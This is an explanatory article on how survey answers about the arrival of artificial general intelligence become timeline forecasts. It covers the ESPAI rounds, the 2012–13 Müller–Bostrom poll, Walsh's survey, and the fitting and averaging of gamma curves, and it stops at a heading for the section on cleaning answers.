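# How survey answers about the arrival of artificial general intelligence are turned into timelines

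## What a survey-based timeline shows

A survey-based AI timeline combines many people's answers into an estimate of how likely machines are to reach some level of ability by each future year. The level that attracts the most interest is artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches or exceeds people across nearly all intellectual or economic work. Researchers have polled specialists on such questions since at least 2009. One large series is the Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI), run by AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, California. Katja Grace led all four rounds, which took place in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024, according to her AI Impacts *FAQ*.

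The 2023 round produced the much-quoted forecast of a 10% chance of "high-level machine intelligence" (HLMI) by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2047, reported in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024). The journal version, published under the same title in October 2025 (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues), repeated both figures. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), researchers who answered in December 2024 gave a 50% date of 2042, which AI Impacts published only in September 2026. The 2023 round is still a good one to learn from because AI Impacts released the anonymized answers and *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) examines the calculation in detail.

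### Reading the curve

Both headline figures are points on a cumulative curve, which gives, for each year t, the probability F(t) that the event has happened by then. F never falls, since anything that has happened by 2030 has also happened by 2040. The probability that the event happens between years a and b is F(b) − F(a). The 10%, 50% and 90% dates are the years in which F reaches those values.

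Adamczewski reads two further points off the same HLMI curve, 20% by 2031 and 80% by 2110. The 90% date must therefore lie beyond 2110, which few people would guess from the headline. Subtraction gives the probability for each stretch of years:

| Period | Probability that HLMI becomes feasible in it | Average per year |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 to 2027 | 10% | about 2.5 points |
| 2027 to 2031 | 10% | about 2.5 points |
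| 2031 to 2047 | 30% | about 1.9 points |
| 2047 to 2110 | 30% | about 0.5 points |
| after 2110, or never | 20% | |

The last column is rough because the dates are rounded, but it shows that 2047 is the year by which HLMI has an even chance of arriving in the combined forecast, not the predicted date, as it is often read. A fifth of the probability lies after 2110. Arrival in 2035 or 2080 would not refute the forecast.

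The other misreading is to confuse the 50% date, 2047, with the most likely year. The most likely year is the one in which the curve rises fastest, which happens early on, and by the 2040s the rise has already slowed. The 50% date comes much later than the steepest part because arrival can't be earlier than today but has no latest possible date, and a minority of very distant answers stretches the upper half of the curve over many decades. Even in the steepest years, each year adds only two or three percentage points.

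Adamczewski recommends against quoting the 50% year alone and suggests giving two points, such as the 20% and 80% dates, to show the spread. The published headline gives two points, but both come from the lower half of the curve.

### What HLMI and FAOL mean

Grace and colleagues told respondents that HLMI exists when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". They asked respondents to "Ignore aspects of tasks for which being a human is intrinsically advantageous", such as being accepted as a jury member, and to "Think feasibility, not adoption". Respondents also had to assume that "human scientific activity continues without major negative disruption", so their forecasts are conditional and don't account for events such as a war that stops research for twenty years.

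Other respondents were asked about full automation of labor (FAOL), which is defined by occupations instead of tasks. An occupation counts as fully automatable once "unaided machines can accomplish it better and more cheaply than human workers". FAOL arrives "when all occupations are fully automatable", meaning that for any occupation, "machines could be built to carry out the task better and more ..." than people. The instructions about human advantages and feasibility also applied to this question.

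Both definitions include the instruction "Think feasibility, not adoption." A hospital might go on employing surgeons for decades after a machine could replace them, but the condition for surgeons would have been met as soon as such a machine was possible. Neither date is therefore a forecast of unemployment. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report from the research organization RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) distinguish between when a capability exists, when it is used in products and workflows, and when it has measurable effects on society. They note that productivity gains from electrifying American factories came two to four decades after the first adoption, though software may spread much faster. HLMI and FAOL both refer to when the capability exists. The RAND report wrongly describes FAOL as requiring economic deployment, which the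 survey's wording rules out.

Both definitions are stricter than that of AGI. AGI only has to match people at nearly all work, whereas HLMI requires machines to do every task better and at lower cost than people, and FAOL requires the same for every occupation. Taken literally, these definitions mean that AGI could arrive well before either milestone, and that using an HLMI date for AGI errs on the late side. But it is unclear how literally respondents took the wording, because they put the 50% date for FAOL at 2116, almost 70 years after the one for HLMI.

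A lower bar for AGI can produce a very different answer. Cybernews, a news outlet, polled 103 researchers in October 2026 and defined AGI as a system that handles a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that 22.3% of them answered that AGI already exists. The poll is recent and its sample is small, so its result can't be compared directly with the ESPAI figures. The two surveys also use different definitions, so their results don't answer the same question.

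### From questionnaire to chart

The line in the published chart comes from processing the 2023 survey answers in six steps, each of which rests on an assumption. No respondent drew a curve, and most never named 2047.

1. Choose the respondents. AI Impacts collected the names of people who had published in 2022 at six leading AI venues, reached 18,459 working email addresses and received 2,778 responses, a rate of 15%. It offered $50 for taking part, after a pilot in which the paid group answered far more often than the unpaid one. To read the result as the opinion of AI researchers is to assume that the 15% who replied think much like the 85% who did not. The team found no sign of a large distortion, although AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) records that authors with over 1,000 citations were only 69% as likely to take part as the average invitee.

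2. Ask for a few year-probability pairs. Each respondent supplied three. Half received fixed-probabilities questions (in how many years will the chance be 10%, 50% and 90%?) and half fixed-years questions (what is the chance within 10, 20 and 40 years?). This takes for granted that people hold beliefs definite enough for three numbers to express them. The organizers did not demand much deliberation: on the opening page of AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022), the preceding round, they requested "current best guesses" and put the whole questionnaire at about 15 minutes.

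3. Clean the answers. Where someone had typed 2033 into a box meant for a number of years, the team changed it to 10. It deleted sets of answers in which the probability fell as time went on, something 196 participants had produced at least once. It replaced "never" with 100 million years, and found that the exact size of that number made no difference. All this assumes that an analyst can tell a slip of the pen from an unusual opinion.

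4. Fit a curve to each person. Three points do not make a line, so the team ran a standard formula for waiting times, the gamma distribution, as near to them as it would go. The fitted curve stands in for what the respondent would have answered about all the years nobody asked about, and that is an assumption respondents had no chance to correct, because they never saw their curves.

5. Combine the curves. For every year, the team took the mean of the heights of all the individual curves, and the result is the aggregate curve. A plain mean assumes that each respondent deserves the same weight, whether or not that person has any gift for forecasting.

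6. Draw the result. Somebody has to decide which milestone goes in the abstract, which points on the line to quote and what sort of shading to put around it. The assumption is that a reader who sees only those choices will come away with a fair idea of the rest.

Anyone with the released data can test the assumptions in steps 4 and 5 by replacing the formula or the mean and seeing how far the date moves. It is harder to test whether the 85% who didn't respond would have answered differently, because the data doesn't include their opinions. Comparing their citation counts with those of the respondents gives only indirect evidence of what they think.

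### Three kinds of uncertainty

Charts of these forecasts usually carry bars, bands or a haze of thin lines. They can stand for quite different things.

One kind of uncertainty in a survey-based timeline is each respondent's own. In the fixed-probabilities version of the question about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), the median answers that Adamczewski tabulates were 5 years for a 10% chance, 20 years for 50% and 50 years for 90%. Someone who gave exactly those answers in 2023 would have seen a 10% chance of HLMI by 2028, a 50% chance by 2043 and a 90% chance by 2073. The 45 years between the first and last dates measure that person's uncertainty.

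Respondents also disagree with each other. On the 50% question, the respondent at the 15th percentile answered 7 years, which is 2030, and the respondent at the 85th answered 50 years, which is 2073.

Sampling error is how far the average would move if chance had brought in a different set of researchers from the same population. It shrinks roughly with the square root of the number of answers. The number of answers about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) rose from 461 in 2022 to 1,714 in 2023, so the band around the average should have become about half as wide even if opinions had stayed as scattered as before. Grace and colleagues warn under their chart that the narrower band comes from the larger sample and does not mean respondents' predictions had converged.

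The aggregate curve combines each respondent's uncertainty with the disagreement between respondents, and the two can't be separated from the curve alone. Suppose one respondent is certain of 2030 and another is certain of 2090. The mean of their curves jumps to 50% in 2030, stays flat for sixty years and jumps to 100% in 2090. Two respondents who each give even odds to 2030 and 2090 would produce the same mean curve, even though they agree completely and are both uncertain. Where the variances exist, the variance of the averaged distribution is the average of the individual variances plus the variance of the individual means, but the chart shows only the total.

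The bars and bands in these charts show different things. In their chart of milestones, Grace and colleagues draw bars from the 25% date to the 75% date and label them as "an aggregate of uncertainty expressed by participants, not estimation uncertainty", so the bars combine each respondent's own doubt with disagreement among respondents. In their HLMI chart, the shaded band is a 95% confidence interval, which reflects sampling error, and the thin lines behind it are the curves of a few randomly chosen respondents. Adamczewski thinks a few random curves show the disagreement too vaguely, so he shades the middle half of respondents. On his combined measure of task and occupation automation, the middle half put the chance by 2048 anywhere from 1% to 60%. That range seems much more informative than the confidence band, which a casual reader could easily mistake for it.

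None of these methods accounts for an error that the respondents share. A very large survey would measure the average opinion of AI researchers almost exactly, but that average could still be wrong by decades. Grace and colleagues acknowledge that, as far as they know, their participants have no unusual skill at forecasting.

### Forecasts that use no survey answers

Other well-known AGI dates come from calculation. Sarma and colleagues treat surveys separately from compute-centric models, which project when available computing power will reach some anchor, typically an estimate of how much computation the human brain performs. The most influential of these models comes from the Biological Anchors report, which Ajeya Cotra wrote in 2020 for the funder Open Philanthropy. Its median estimate was about 2050, and later analyses with updated trend data move it to around 2030. A related method,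 trend extrapolation, extends a line of past benchmark scores into the future.

A compute-based date can shift a great deal with a different guess about hardware prices or the right anchor, but it doesn't depend on a questionnaire's wording or response rate. When a compute model gives 2030 and a survey gives 2047, the difference may come from the evidence, the method or the definition of the target, and readers can't tell which from the two dates alone.

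A timeline is survey-based if its numbers come from people's answers, even if those answers are about a benchmark score. METR, an organization that tests AI systems, measures the length of software task, in human working time, that a model can complete at a given success rate. Extending METR's past measurements into the future produces a trend forecast. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports people's forecasts for the same benchmark, collected in spring 2026. The median expert gave even odds that a model would succeed 80% of the time on tasks of eight hours or more in 2030 or earlier. The median year was 2028 among superforecasters, who are chosen for their record of accurate prediction, and 2037 among the public. These are survey forecasts because each median summarizes a spread of answers from a sample of people to a specific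 question.

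## The 2012–13 poll by Müller and Bostrom: median answers without a fitted formula

The simplest way to turn a poll into a timeline is to take the median answer to each question. Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom, two philosophers at the University of Oxford, did this with a poll they ran in 2012 and 2013, and got a 50% date of 2040. Unlike later analysts, they didn't fit curves to individual respondents' answers, so their date depends mostly on the question and on who answered it.

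### Earlier polls

The oldest known poll on the subject dates from 1972. In *Machines and the Theory of Intelligence*, Michie (1973) reported the views of 67 British and American computer scientists working in or close to the field. They estimated how many years it would take for a computing system to show adult human-level intelligence. Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee (2019), in *Forecasting Transformative AI*, describe them as the audience of a lecture series at University College London. But Michie mentions the lectures only as the origin of his article, and according to AI Impacts' *Michie Survey*, it is unclear whether he ran the poll himself.

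Stuart, in *Self-assessment in expert AI predictions*, lists the answers as head counts. Nobody chose 5 years, one person chose 10, 16 chose 20, 20 chose 50, and 26 chose more than 50. Müller and Bostrom reprint almost the same numbers as percentages, but these add up to 62, so they are probably head counts too. The median of the 63 answers is 50 years, which gives 2022. Grace (2015), in *Michie and overoptimism*, notes that respondents apparently had only five options, so people who expected 35 years may have rounded up to 50.

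*How long until human-level AI?* (Baum, Goertzel and Goertzel 2011) reports a poll of 21 people attending a conference on AGI in March 2009. They were asked when AI would pass a Turing test (hold a conversation well enough to pass for a person), match a third-grade pupil, do Nobel-quality science and surpass humans. For the Turing test, the median dates were 2020 for a 10% chance, 2040 for 50% and 2075 for 90%, according to AI Impacts' *AGI-09 Survey*. Seventeen of the 21 were doing AI research, according to *How Long Till Human-Level AI?* (Goertzel, Baum and Goertzel 2010). But people who attend a conference devoted to building AGI probably lean towards expecting it soon, a bias AI Impacts warns about.

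The answers had been very different at AI@50, a 2006 conference at Dartmouth College, where 123 people answered a question about when machines would be able to simulate every aspect of human intelligence. About 41% chose "more than 50 years" and another 41% chose "never". The two conferences were less than three years apart, so the difference is probably due more to who attended and what the organizers asked than to any change in the field.

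### The groups and the question

Müller and Bostrom (2016), in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, wanted a larger and more varied sample, and sent their questionnaire to four groups:

| Group | Invited | Answered | Response rate | Share of all answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PT-AI: participants in a 2011 conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | 88 | 43 | 49% | 25% |
| AGI: participants in two AGI conferences in Oxford, December 2012 | 111 | 72 | 65% | 42% |
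| EETN: members of the Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence | about 250 | 26 | 10% | 15% |
| TOP100: the 100 most-cited living authors in AI | 100 | 29 | 29% | 17% |
| All | 549 | 170 | 31% | 100% |

The PT-AI group consisted mostly of theorists, many of them sceptical of claims that progress would be easy. The AGI group did mostly technical work and wanted the field to return to general intelligence as a goal. Both groups had attended conferences that Müller or Bostrom had organized or hosted, and both answered at much higher rates than the other two. A few people belonged to more than one group. Each received only one questionnaire, but Müller and Bostrom counted the reply once for each group, so the 170 answers may come from slightly fewer than 170 people.

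Müller and Bostrom coined the term "high-level machine intelligence" (HLMI) in their questionnaire for a machine that "can carry out most human professions at least as well as a ...". They avoided established terms such as "artificial general intelligence" and "singularity" because these might have tied the poll to a particular camp. AI Impacts later kept the name but extended the requirement to every task, so the two sets of HLMI dates refer to different events.

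Müller and Bostrom later had doubts about the word "most", which could mean most of the professions on a list or the professions in which most people work. The difference could be large, since machines able to replace drivers, shop assistants, cleaners and clerks could do the work of a great many people but only a small share of the listed professions.

Müller and Bostrom asked respondents to assume that science would continue without major disruption and to give the years by which they saw a 10%, 50% and 90% probability that HLMI would exist. For each probability, respondents could pick a year from 2012 to 5000 or tick a box marked "never".

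### From 170 answers to three points

The table shows the median year for each group, with the mean in brackets.

| Group | 10% chance | 50% chance | 90% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| PT-AI | 2023 (2043) | 2048 (2092) | 2080 (2247) |
| AGI | 2022 (2033) | 2040 (2073) | 2065 (2130) |
| EETN | 2020 (2033) | 2050 (2097) | 2093 (2292) |
| TOP100 | 2024 (2034) | 2050 (2072) | 2070 (2168) |
| All | 2022 (2036) | 2040 (2081) | 2075 (2183) |
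| Standard deviation, all | 59 years | 153 years | 396 years |

The median, the middle answer when all are put in order, was 2022 for the 10% question, 2040 for the 50% question and 2075 for the 90% question. The timeline consists of these three years plotted at heights of 10%, 50% and 90%, with nothing between the points. A straight line from the first point to the second would give a 28% chance of HLMI by 2030, but drawing it adds an assumption that no respondent made.

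The three medians need not describe anyone who took part, because the person in the middle can change from one question to the next. Suppose that three people give these years for 10%, 50% and 90%:

- Ann: 2020, 2030, 2080
- Ben: 2025, 2045, 2060
- Cara: 2035, 2040, 2100

The medians are 2025 (Ben's answer), 2040 (Cara's) and 2080 (Ann's), so no one person gave all three. The medians will still be in the right order, because if nobody's 50% year is earlier than their own 10% year, the median 50% year can't be earlier than the median 10% year.

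A more serious drawback is that medians can hide disagreement. If three people are each almost certain of the date, their 10%, 50% and 90% dates might be 2028, 2030 and 2032 for the first, 2048, 2050 and 2052 for the second, and 2088, 2090 and 2092 for the third. The medians are 2048, 2050 and 2052. On a chart, the group appears to know the date to within a few years, although its members are up to 60 years apart. Similarly, the 53 years between Müller and Bostrom's median 10% and 90% dates roughly reflect how unsure a middling respondent was, but are only a weak measure of how much respondents differed from one another. The standard deviations in the table measure those differences better, though a few extreme answers inflate them.

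Those extreme answers, which can only lie on the late side, also explain why the means are so much later than the medians. If one of the 163 people who gave a year for the 50% question had answered 5000 instead of 2040, the mean would have been about 18 years later. In the Greek group, with only 26 answers, a similar change at 90% would have added more than a century to the mean. The median would hardly have moved in either case. Overall, the mean is later than the median by 14 years at 10%, 41 years at 50% and 108 years at 90%, so an analyst who preferred means could have reported a 50% date of 2081 from the same answers.

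A mean cannot include an answer of "never". Two respondents (1.2%) chose it for the 10% question, seven (4.1%) for the 50% question and 28 (16.5%) for the 90% question. Müller and Bostrom left these answers out of their averages. If they also left them out of the medians, as seems likely, then 2075 is the median for the 90% question only among the 142 people who named a year. A median could have included the "never" answers by ranking them after the year 5000. The 90% date would then fall about 60% of the way through the answers that named a year, and would probably be somewhat later than 2075. The 50% date would barely change.

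Respondents who ticked "never" at 90% could still think HLMI more likely than not, since their answer means only that the chance of HLMI never reaches 90%. Some respondents seem to have been inconsistent about such extremes. In a warm-up question about promising research approaches, 17.8% ticked "No method will ever contribute to this aim", but hardly anyone later ticked "never" for a 10% chance.

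A later survey gives some idea of how much the missing curves matter. Gruetzemacher and colleagues collected 164 complete responses at three AI conferences in 2018 and analysed them in several ways. One question concerned the number of years until a single, broadly capable system could do 99% of the tasks that people are paid to do:

| Method | 10% chance | 50% chance | 90% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
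| Median answer to each question | 30 years | 50 years | 100 years |
| Mean answer to each question | 58 years | 106 years | 219 years |
| Curve fitted to each person, combined by a median | 28 years | 56 years | 99 years |

In this survey, switching from medians to means roughly doubled the predicted time until artificial general intelligence, while fitting curves to the answers changed the dates by only a few years.

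### How much the sample matters

Participants in the AGI conferences gave 72 of the 170 answers, more than any other group, and their median 50% date, 2040, was the earliest. The medians of the other groups were 2048, 2050 and 2050. The overall median was still 2040, which can happen when many people in different groups choose the same round year. In their summary, Müller and Bostrom are more careful and give a range for the 50% date, "around 2040-2050".

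Many readers would care most about the opinion of the most-cited authors, but only 29 of them responded. Their median dates were 2024 for a 10% chance, 2050 for 50% and 2070 for 90%. AI Impacts' summary of the poll, *Müller and Bostrom AI Progress Poll*, lists 2022, 2040 and 2075 for this group, but those are the medians for all respondents combined. The mistake makes the group's 50% date ten years too early. The most-cited authors gave later dates than the full sample at 10% and 50%, but an earlier one at 90%.

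Those who declined to answer may also have differed from those who responded. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, a long-standing critic of AI who had given a keynote at the PT-AI conference, replied, "I wouldn't think of responding to such a biased questionnaire." To check whether sceptics were staying away, Müller and Bostrom picked 28 non-respondents at random from the PT-AI and TOP100 groups and urged them by personal email to take part. Three did. The two from TOP100 expected HLMI sooner than their group's median, and the one from PT-AI put the 50% date 55 years later than that group's median. Müller and Bostrom found no support for the concern that non-respondents expected later dates, but conceded that the sample was too small for confidence. People who respond to a personal appeal may also differ from those who, like Dreyfus, think the survey itself is misguided.

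Toby Walsh, an AI researcher in Sydney, suspected that specialists outside the AGI community would give later dates. For Walsh (2017), in *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment*, he put the same definition of HLMI to authors from two leading AI conferences, to robotics specialists and to readers of a news article about a poker-playing program. The medians, with Müller and Bostrom's for comparison, were:

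| Respondents | Answers | 10% chance | 50% chance | 90% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walsh: AI authors | 200 | 2035 | 2061 | 2109 |
| Walsh: robotics specialists | 101 | 2033 | 2065 | 2118 |
| Walsh: news readers | 548 | 2026 | 2039 | 2060 |
| Müller and Bostrom: all | 170 | 2022 | 2040 | 2075 |
| Müller and Bostrom: TOP100 | 29 | 2024 | 2050 | 2070 |

Walsh's experts put the 50% date more than 20 years later than Müller and Bostrom's sample did. Yet he asked four years later, after well-publicized advances in deep learning that might have been expected to bring the date closer. Of the groups Walsh surveyed, his news readers gave the answers closest to those of Müller and Bostrom's respondents. That fits Walsh's suspicion, but the make-up of the sample can't explain the whole gap. The most-cited authors in the earlier poll were not AGI enthusiasts as a group, and they still gave a 50%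 date 11 years earlier than Walsh's AI authors did and a 90% date 39 years earlier.

Some of the remaining difference may come from the form of the question. Walsh's respondents first judged whether each of 70 occupations was at risk of automation, which may have made them think harder about the difficult ones. They then chose from a short list: 2025, 2030, 2040, 2050, 2075, 2100, after 2100 or never. Walsh found each median by interpolating between the two nearest options, so 2061 and 2065 are estimates within a 25-year gap, and the four-year difference between them means little. His 90% dates for the two expert groups are even less reliable, because both fall after 2100, the last year on the list, and so depend on what date one assumes for the "after 2100" answers.

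A poll with even coarser options may produce no date. In 2016 Oren Etzioni, another AI researcher, asked Fellows of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence when "superintelligence" would arrive. The term meant an intellect much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field. Walsh recounts that 80 of the 193 Fellows replied. None chose the next 10 years, 7.5% chose 10 to 25 years, 67.5% chose more than 25 years and 25% chose never. The median answer is "more than 25 years", which could mean 2045 or 2500.

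## The 2016 survey: a gamma curve for each respondent, then an average

Three medians, such as those Müller and Bostrom reported, give no probability for the years between them. In 2016, AI Impacts and researchers at Oxford and Yale estimated those probabilities by fitting a cumulative curve to each respondent's answers and averaging the curves. They then read the dates off the average. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) reported a 10% chance of HLMI within 9 years and a 50% chance within 45. The journal version (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2018) has the same title, method and results. AI Impacts used the same procedure in 2022 and 2023, so the 2047 date also comes from an averaged curve.

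### The respondents and their answers

The team wrote to 1,634 researchers who had published papers at the 2015 NIPS and ICML conferences, two of the main venues for machine-learning research. Between 3 May and 28 June 2016, 352 (21%) responded. The questionnaire took about 12 minutes, and the team offered a financial reward for completing it. The invitation did not mention the subject, because people with strong views about the future of AI might otherwise have been the most likely to respond.

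To see how non-respondents differed from respondents, Grace and colleagues compared the public profiles of respondents with those of 399 authors who had not replied. The non-respondents had more citations on average (4,528 against 2,741) and more years in the field (11.1 against 8.6). The team called these differences small. They are too large to be chance, but neither citations nor seniority predicted a respondent's HLMI date, so the differences probably did not change the result much. The comparison would not detect a difference of opinion between the two groups.

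No respondent saw every question. The HLMI question drew 259 responses and the FAOL question 97, before the team removed unusable ones. Each respondent gave three year-probability pairs. AI Impacts' *2016 ESPAI questions printout* shows that some people answered the fixed-probabilities questions, for 10%, 50% and 90%. The others answered the fixed-years questions, for 10, 20 and 40 years for HLMI and 10, 20 and 50 years for FAOL. The 40 was a typo for 50, according to AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016), and later surveys kept it so that answers would stay comparable.

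The two formats are the main reason for fitting curves. If one person answers "5, 20 and 50 years" and another answers "10%, 25% and 60%", an analyst can't average their answers directly, because one set consists of years and the other of probabilities. With a complete curve for each person, the analyst can read off both people's probabilities for any year and average those. Adamczewski mentions that only complete curves allow the 2016 and 2023 surveys to be compared for the same calendar year, since "in 10 years" meant 2026 to respondents in the first and 2033 to respondents in the second.

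The questionnaire also allowed a date to be estimated indirectly, without fitting a curve. Respondents stated how long they had worked in their area of AI and what fraction of the distance to human-level performance had been covered in that time. If someone had worked for 6 years and seen a quarter of the distance covered, the rest would take another 18 years at the same pace. The headline dates do not use these answers.

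### Fitting a gamma curve to three points

The team assumed that every respondent's beliefs followed a gamma distribution. Its cumulative curve is

F(t; k, θ) = (1/Γ(k)) × ∫₀^(t/θ) u^(k−1) e^(−u) du

where t is the number of years since the survey and Γ(k) is a constant that makes the curve level off at 1. Each respondent has their own values of k and θ.

The scale θ stretches the curve along the time axis, so doubling θ doubles the number of years until each date. The shape k sets the ratio between the waits for late and early dates. The 90% date is about 22 times as far away as the 10% date when k = 1, about 11 times when k = 1.5, and only about 3 times when k = 5. When k is a whole number, the formula describes the time to complete k steps in a row, each of which takes θ years on average and has the same chance of being finished at any moment. Respondents did not need to think of AI research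 this way, and Adamczewski points out that none of the ESPAI analyses before his gave a reason for choosing the gamma.

A computer then searches for the k and θ that bring the curve as close as possible to the respondent's three points. The measure of closeness is the sum of squared errors,

L(k, θ) = [p₁ − F(t₁; k, θ)]² + [p₂ − F(t₂; k, θ)]² + [p₃ − F(t₃; k, θ)]²

where each p is a probability and each t is the year that goes with it. The same expression works for both formats, since it makes no difference whether the respondent supplied the years or the probabilities. Squaring stops errors in opposite directions from cancelling out, and makes one large miss count for more than several small ones.

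Take a respondent, Dan, who answers 5, 20 and 50 years for 10%, 50% and 90%. The table compares two candidate curves.

| Years after the survey | Dan's answer | Curve with k = 1.5, θ = 16.9 | Curve with k = 1.6, θ = 15.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10% | 10.2% | 9.4% |
| 20 | 50% | 50.0% | 50.3% |
| 50 | 90% | 88.4% | 89.5% |
| Sum of squared errors | | 0.00025 | 0.00007 |

Both curves are close, but the one with k = 1.6 has the smaller sum and is very near the best possible fit. It does not pass exactly through all three points, because a formula with two adjustable numbers can match any two sensible points but generally not a third. Some respondents' answers fit much worse than Dan's.

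The rest of the example uses k = 1.5 and θ = 16.9 because the integral then reduces to a formula that most spreadsheets can calculate: F = erf(√x) − (2/√π) √x e^(−x), where x = t/θ and erf is the error function. The 50% date below is year 37 with either pair of values.

Dan's curve is steepest at (k − 1)θ, or about 8 years after the survey, so that is his most likely arrival time. His 50% date is 20 years after the survey, and the mean of his distribution, kθ, is about 25. Dan never stated the 8-year or 25-year figure; both follow from the formula.

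### Averaging the curves

With n respondents, the aggregate curve is the plain mean of their curves' heights in each year:

A(t) = [F₁(t) + F₂(t) + … + Fₙ(t)] / n

The 50% date is the year t at which A(t) = 0.5. Averaging the curves is equivalent to picking a respondent at random and then drawing an arrival date at random from that person's curve. The average of several gamma curves is generally not a gamma curve, so the aggregate can take shapes that no individual's curve can.

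A second respondent, Eva, answers 20, 80 and 200 years, each four times Dan's answer. Her curve has the same k of 1.5, and her θ is 4 × 16.9 = 67.6.

| Years after the survey | Dan | Eva | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10% | 1% | 6% |
| 10 | 24% | 4% | 14% |
| 20 | 50% | 10% | 30% |
| 37 | 78% | 22% | 50% |
| 80 | 98% | 50% | 74% |
| 157 | 100% | 80% | 90% |

The mean reaches 50% in year 37, although Dan's own 50% date is year 20 and Eva's is year 80. Dan considers HLMI likely by year 37, while Eva considers it unlikely.

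Averaging also increases the relative spread of the forecast. The mean curve reaches 10% after about 8 years and 90% after about 157, so its 90% date is about 21 times as far away as its 10% date. For Dan and Eva individually, the ratio is about 11. The mean curve's ratio is larger because the two disagree. Measured in years, Eva's own range is longer than the mean curve's because all her dates are so distant.

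The early part of the average curve comes mostly from respondents who expect HLMI early. When the mean passes 10%, Dan's probability is about 18% and Eva's is below 3%, so he accounts for almost nine-tenths of the total. By year 80 Dan's curve has nearly levelled off, and almost all the remaining increase comes from Eva. In a large sample, a small minority can therefore determine the 10% date. If one respondent in ten is certain that HLMI will arrive within a decade and the other nine are certain that it won't, the average is 10%, even though no respondent gave that probability.

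Averaging the respondents' curves lets a well-informed minority add some probability to the early years, in proportion to its numbers. That seems reasonable if there is no way to tell which respondents are right, but it makes the mean a misleading description of typical opinion. The mean also gives full weight to careless answers. Grace and colleagues cite evidence that combining people's predictions can improve greatly on those of a randomly chosen individual. This evidence supports combining predictions in general, but not choosing the mean over other pooling rules.

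Averaging heights limits the effect of any single answer. A height always lies between 0 and 1, so with 259 respondents one person can move the curve by at most 0.4 percentage points in any year. Averaging the years themselves has no such limit. In the 2023 round, Adamczewski found that the mean answer to the question about a 90% chance of HLMI was about 457,000 years, while the median was 50. The mean was so high because a few people had answered "never", which the team had recorded as an enormous number.

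### The 2016 results

The table sets the dates from the aggregate curves beside the median answers of the respondents who received the fixed-probabilities questions.

| | 10% chance | 50% chance |
|---|---|---|
| HLMI, aggregate curve | 9 years (2025) | 45 years (2061) |
| HLMI, median answer | 15 years | 40 years |
| FAOL, aggregate curve | 20 years (2036) | 122 years (2138) |
| FAOL, median answer | 50 years | 90 years |

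The abstract rounds the 122 years to 120. The medians come from AI Impacts, although the results table in the 2017 paper gives the median for a 50% chance of FAOL as 100 years instead of 90.

The 10% column shows the effect of a minority who expected early arrival. For FAOL, the aggregate reaches 10% in 20 years, while the median respondent named 50 years. Respondents asked the fixed-years questions were even more doubtful, giving a median probability of 0.01% for FAOL within 20 years. Most people in both groups therefore thought full automation within 20 years was much less likely than 10%, and the aggregate reached that level only because others gave it a high probability. HLMI shows the same pattern on a smaller scale. The aggregate reaches 10% in 9 years, but respondents' median probability for 10 years was 1%.

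At 50%, the aggregate dates are instead later than the medians. This is partly because the aggregate includes the fixed-years respondents, who tended to give later dates, while the medians in the table leave them out. Including them cannot explain why the aggregate is earlier than the medians at 10%, because it should have made the aggregate later there too.

The choice of summary matters when comparing surveys. Grace and colleagues compared their HLMI result with Walsh's expert medians of 2061 and 2065, and gave their own figure as 2057, although their aggregate date, 45 years after 2016, is 2061. AI Impacts explains that 2057 is the median answer to the fixed-probabilities question, which most closely matches the questions in earlier surveys. The choice is fair, since Walsh also reported medians, but a reader who knows only the headline date could easily think that one of the two dates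 is a mistake.

A single date for the whole sample also hides large differences between respondents, especially between those who had studied in Asia and those who had studied in North America.

### What the gamma formula assumes

Every gamma curve starts at zero, so each respondent's fitted probability that HLMI exists on the day of the survey is 0%. Few people would have objected to that assumption in 2016, but it would not suit a survey like the Cybernews poll, in which some researchers answered that AGI already existed.

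Every gamma curve also climbs towards 100%, so it can't represent a belief that there is, for example, a one-in-five chance that machines will never do every task better than people. It can only put that probability further into the future. Some later forecasting projects avoid this by asking separately whether the event will happen at all.

Between those two ends, the probability per year has at most one hump. It rises to a peak and then falls if k is above 1, and falls from the start if k is 1 or less. Some people think that either current methods will lead to HLMI within fifteen years, or those methods will stall and the next opportunity will come much later. These people see two likely periods with an unlikely one between them. The gamma formula merges the two likely periods into one and moves some of the probability into the decades they considered least likely.

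The formula also determines how each respondent's fitted forecast would change if HLMI failed to appear. When k is above 1, the chance of arrival in the coming year, given that it hasn't happened yet, keeps rising towards a ceiling of 1/θ. For Dan this ceiling is about 6%. If HLMI still did not exist 150 years after the survey, he might well conclude that something fundamental stood in the way, but his fitted curve would still give it a chance of more than 5% in the following year.

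These assumptions matter most where the curve extends beyond the respondent's answers. Consider someone who gave exactly the median fixed-years answers about FAOL, which were 0% within 10 years, 0.01% within 20 and 3% within 50. All three points lie at the very bottom of the curve, and the 50% date must come from the formula alone. Two quite different gamma curves agree with these answers almost perfectly:

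| | k = 10, θ = 10.1 | k = 5, θ = 29.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Chance within 20 years | 0.004% | 0.07% |
| Chance within 50 years | 3% | 3% |
| 50% date | 98 years | 137 years |

At each of the three years that respondents were judging (10, 20 and 50), the curves differ by less than a tenth of a percentage point, yet their 50% dates are 39 years apart. A least-squares program will choose between such curves based on differences far too small for a respondent to have intended. The 50% date for FAOL, 122 years, is well beyond the last year in the fixed-years questions, so for about half the respondents it depends on extending a curve in this way. The effect on the aggregate may be small, since Adamczewski reanalysed the 2023 answers and found that other formulas changed the combined curves only slightly.

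### Cleaning the answers

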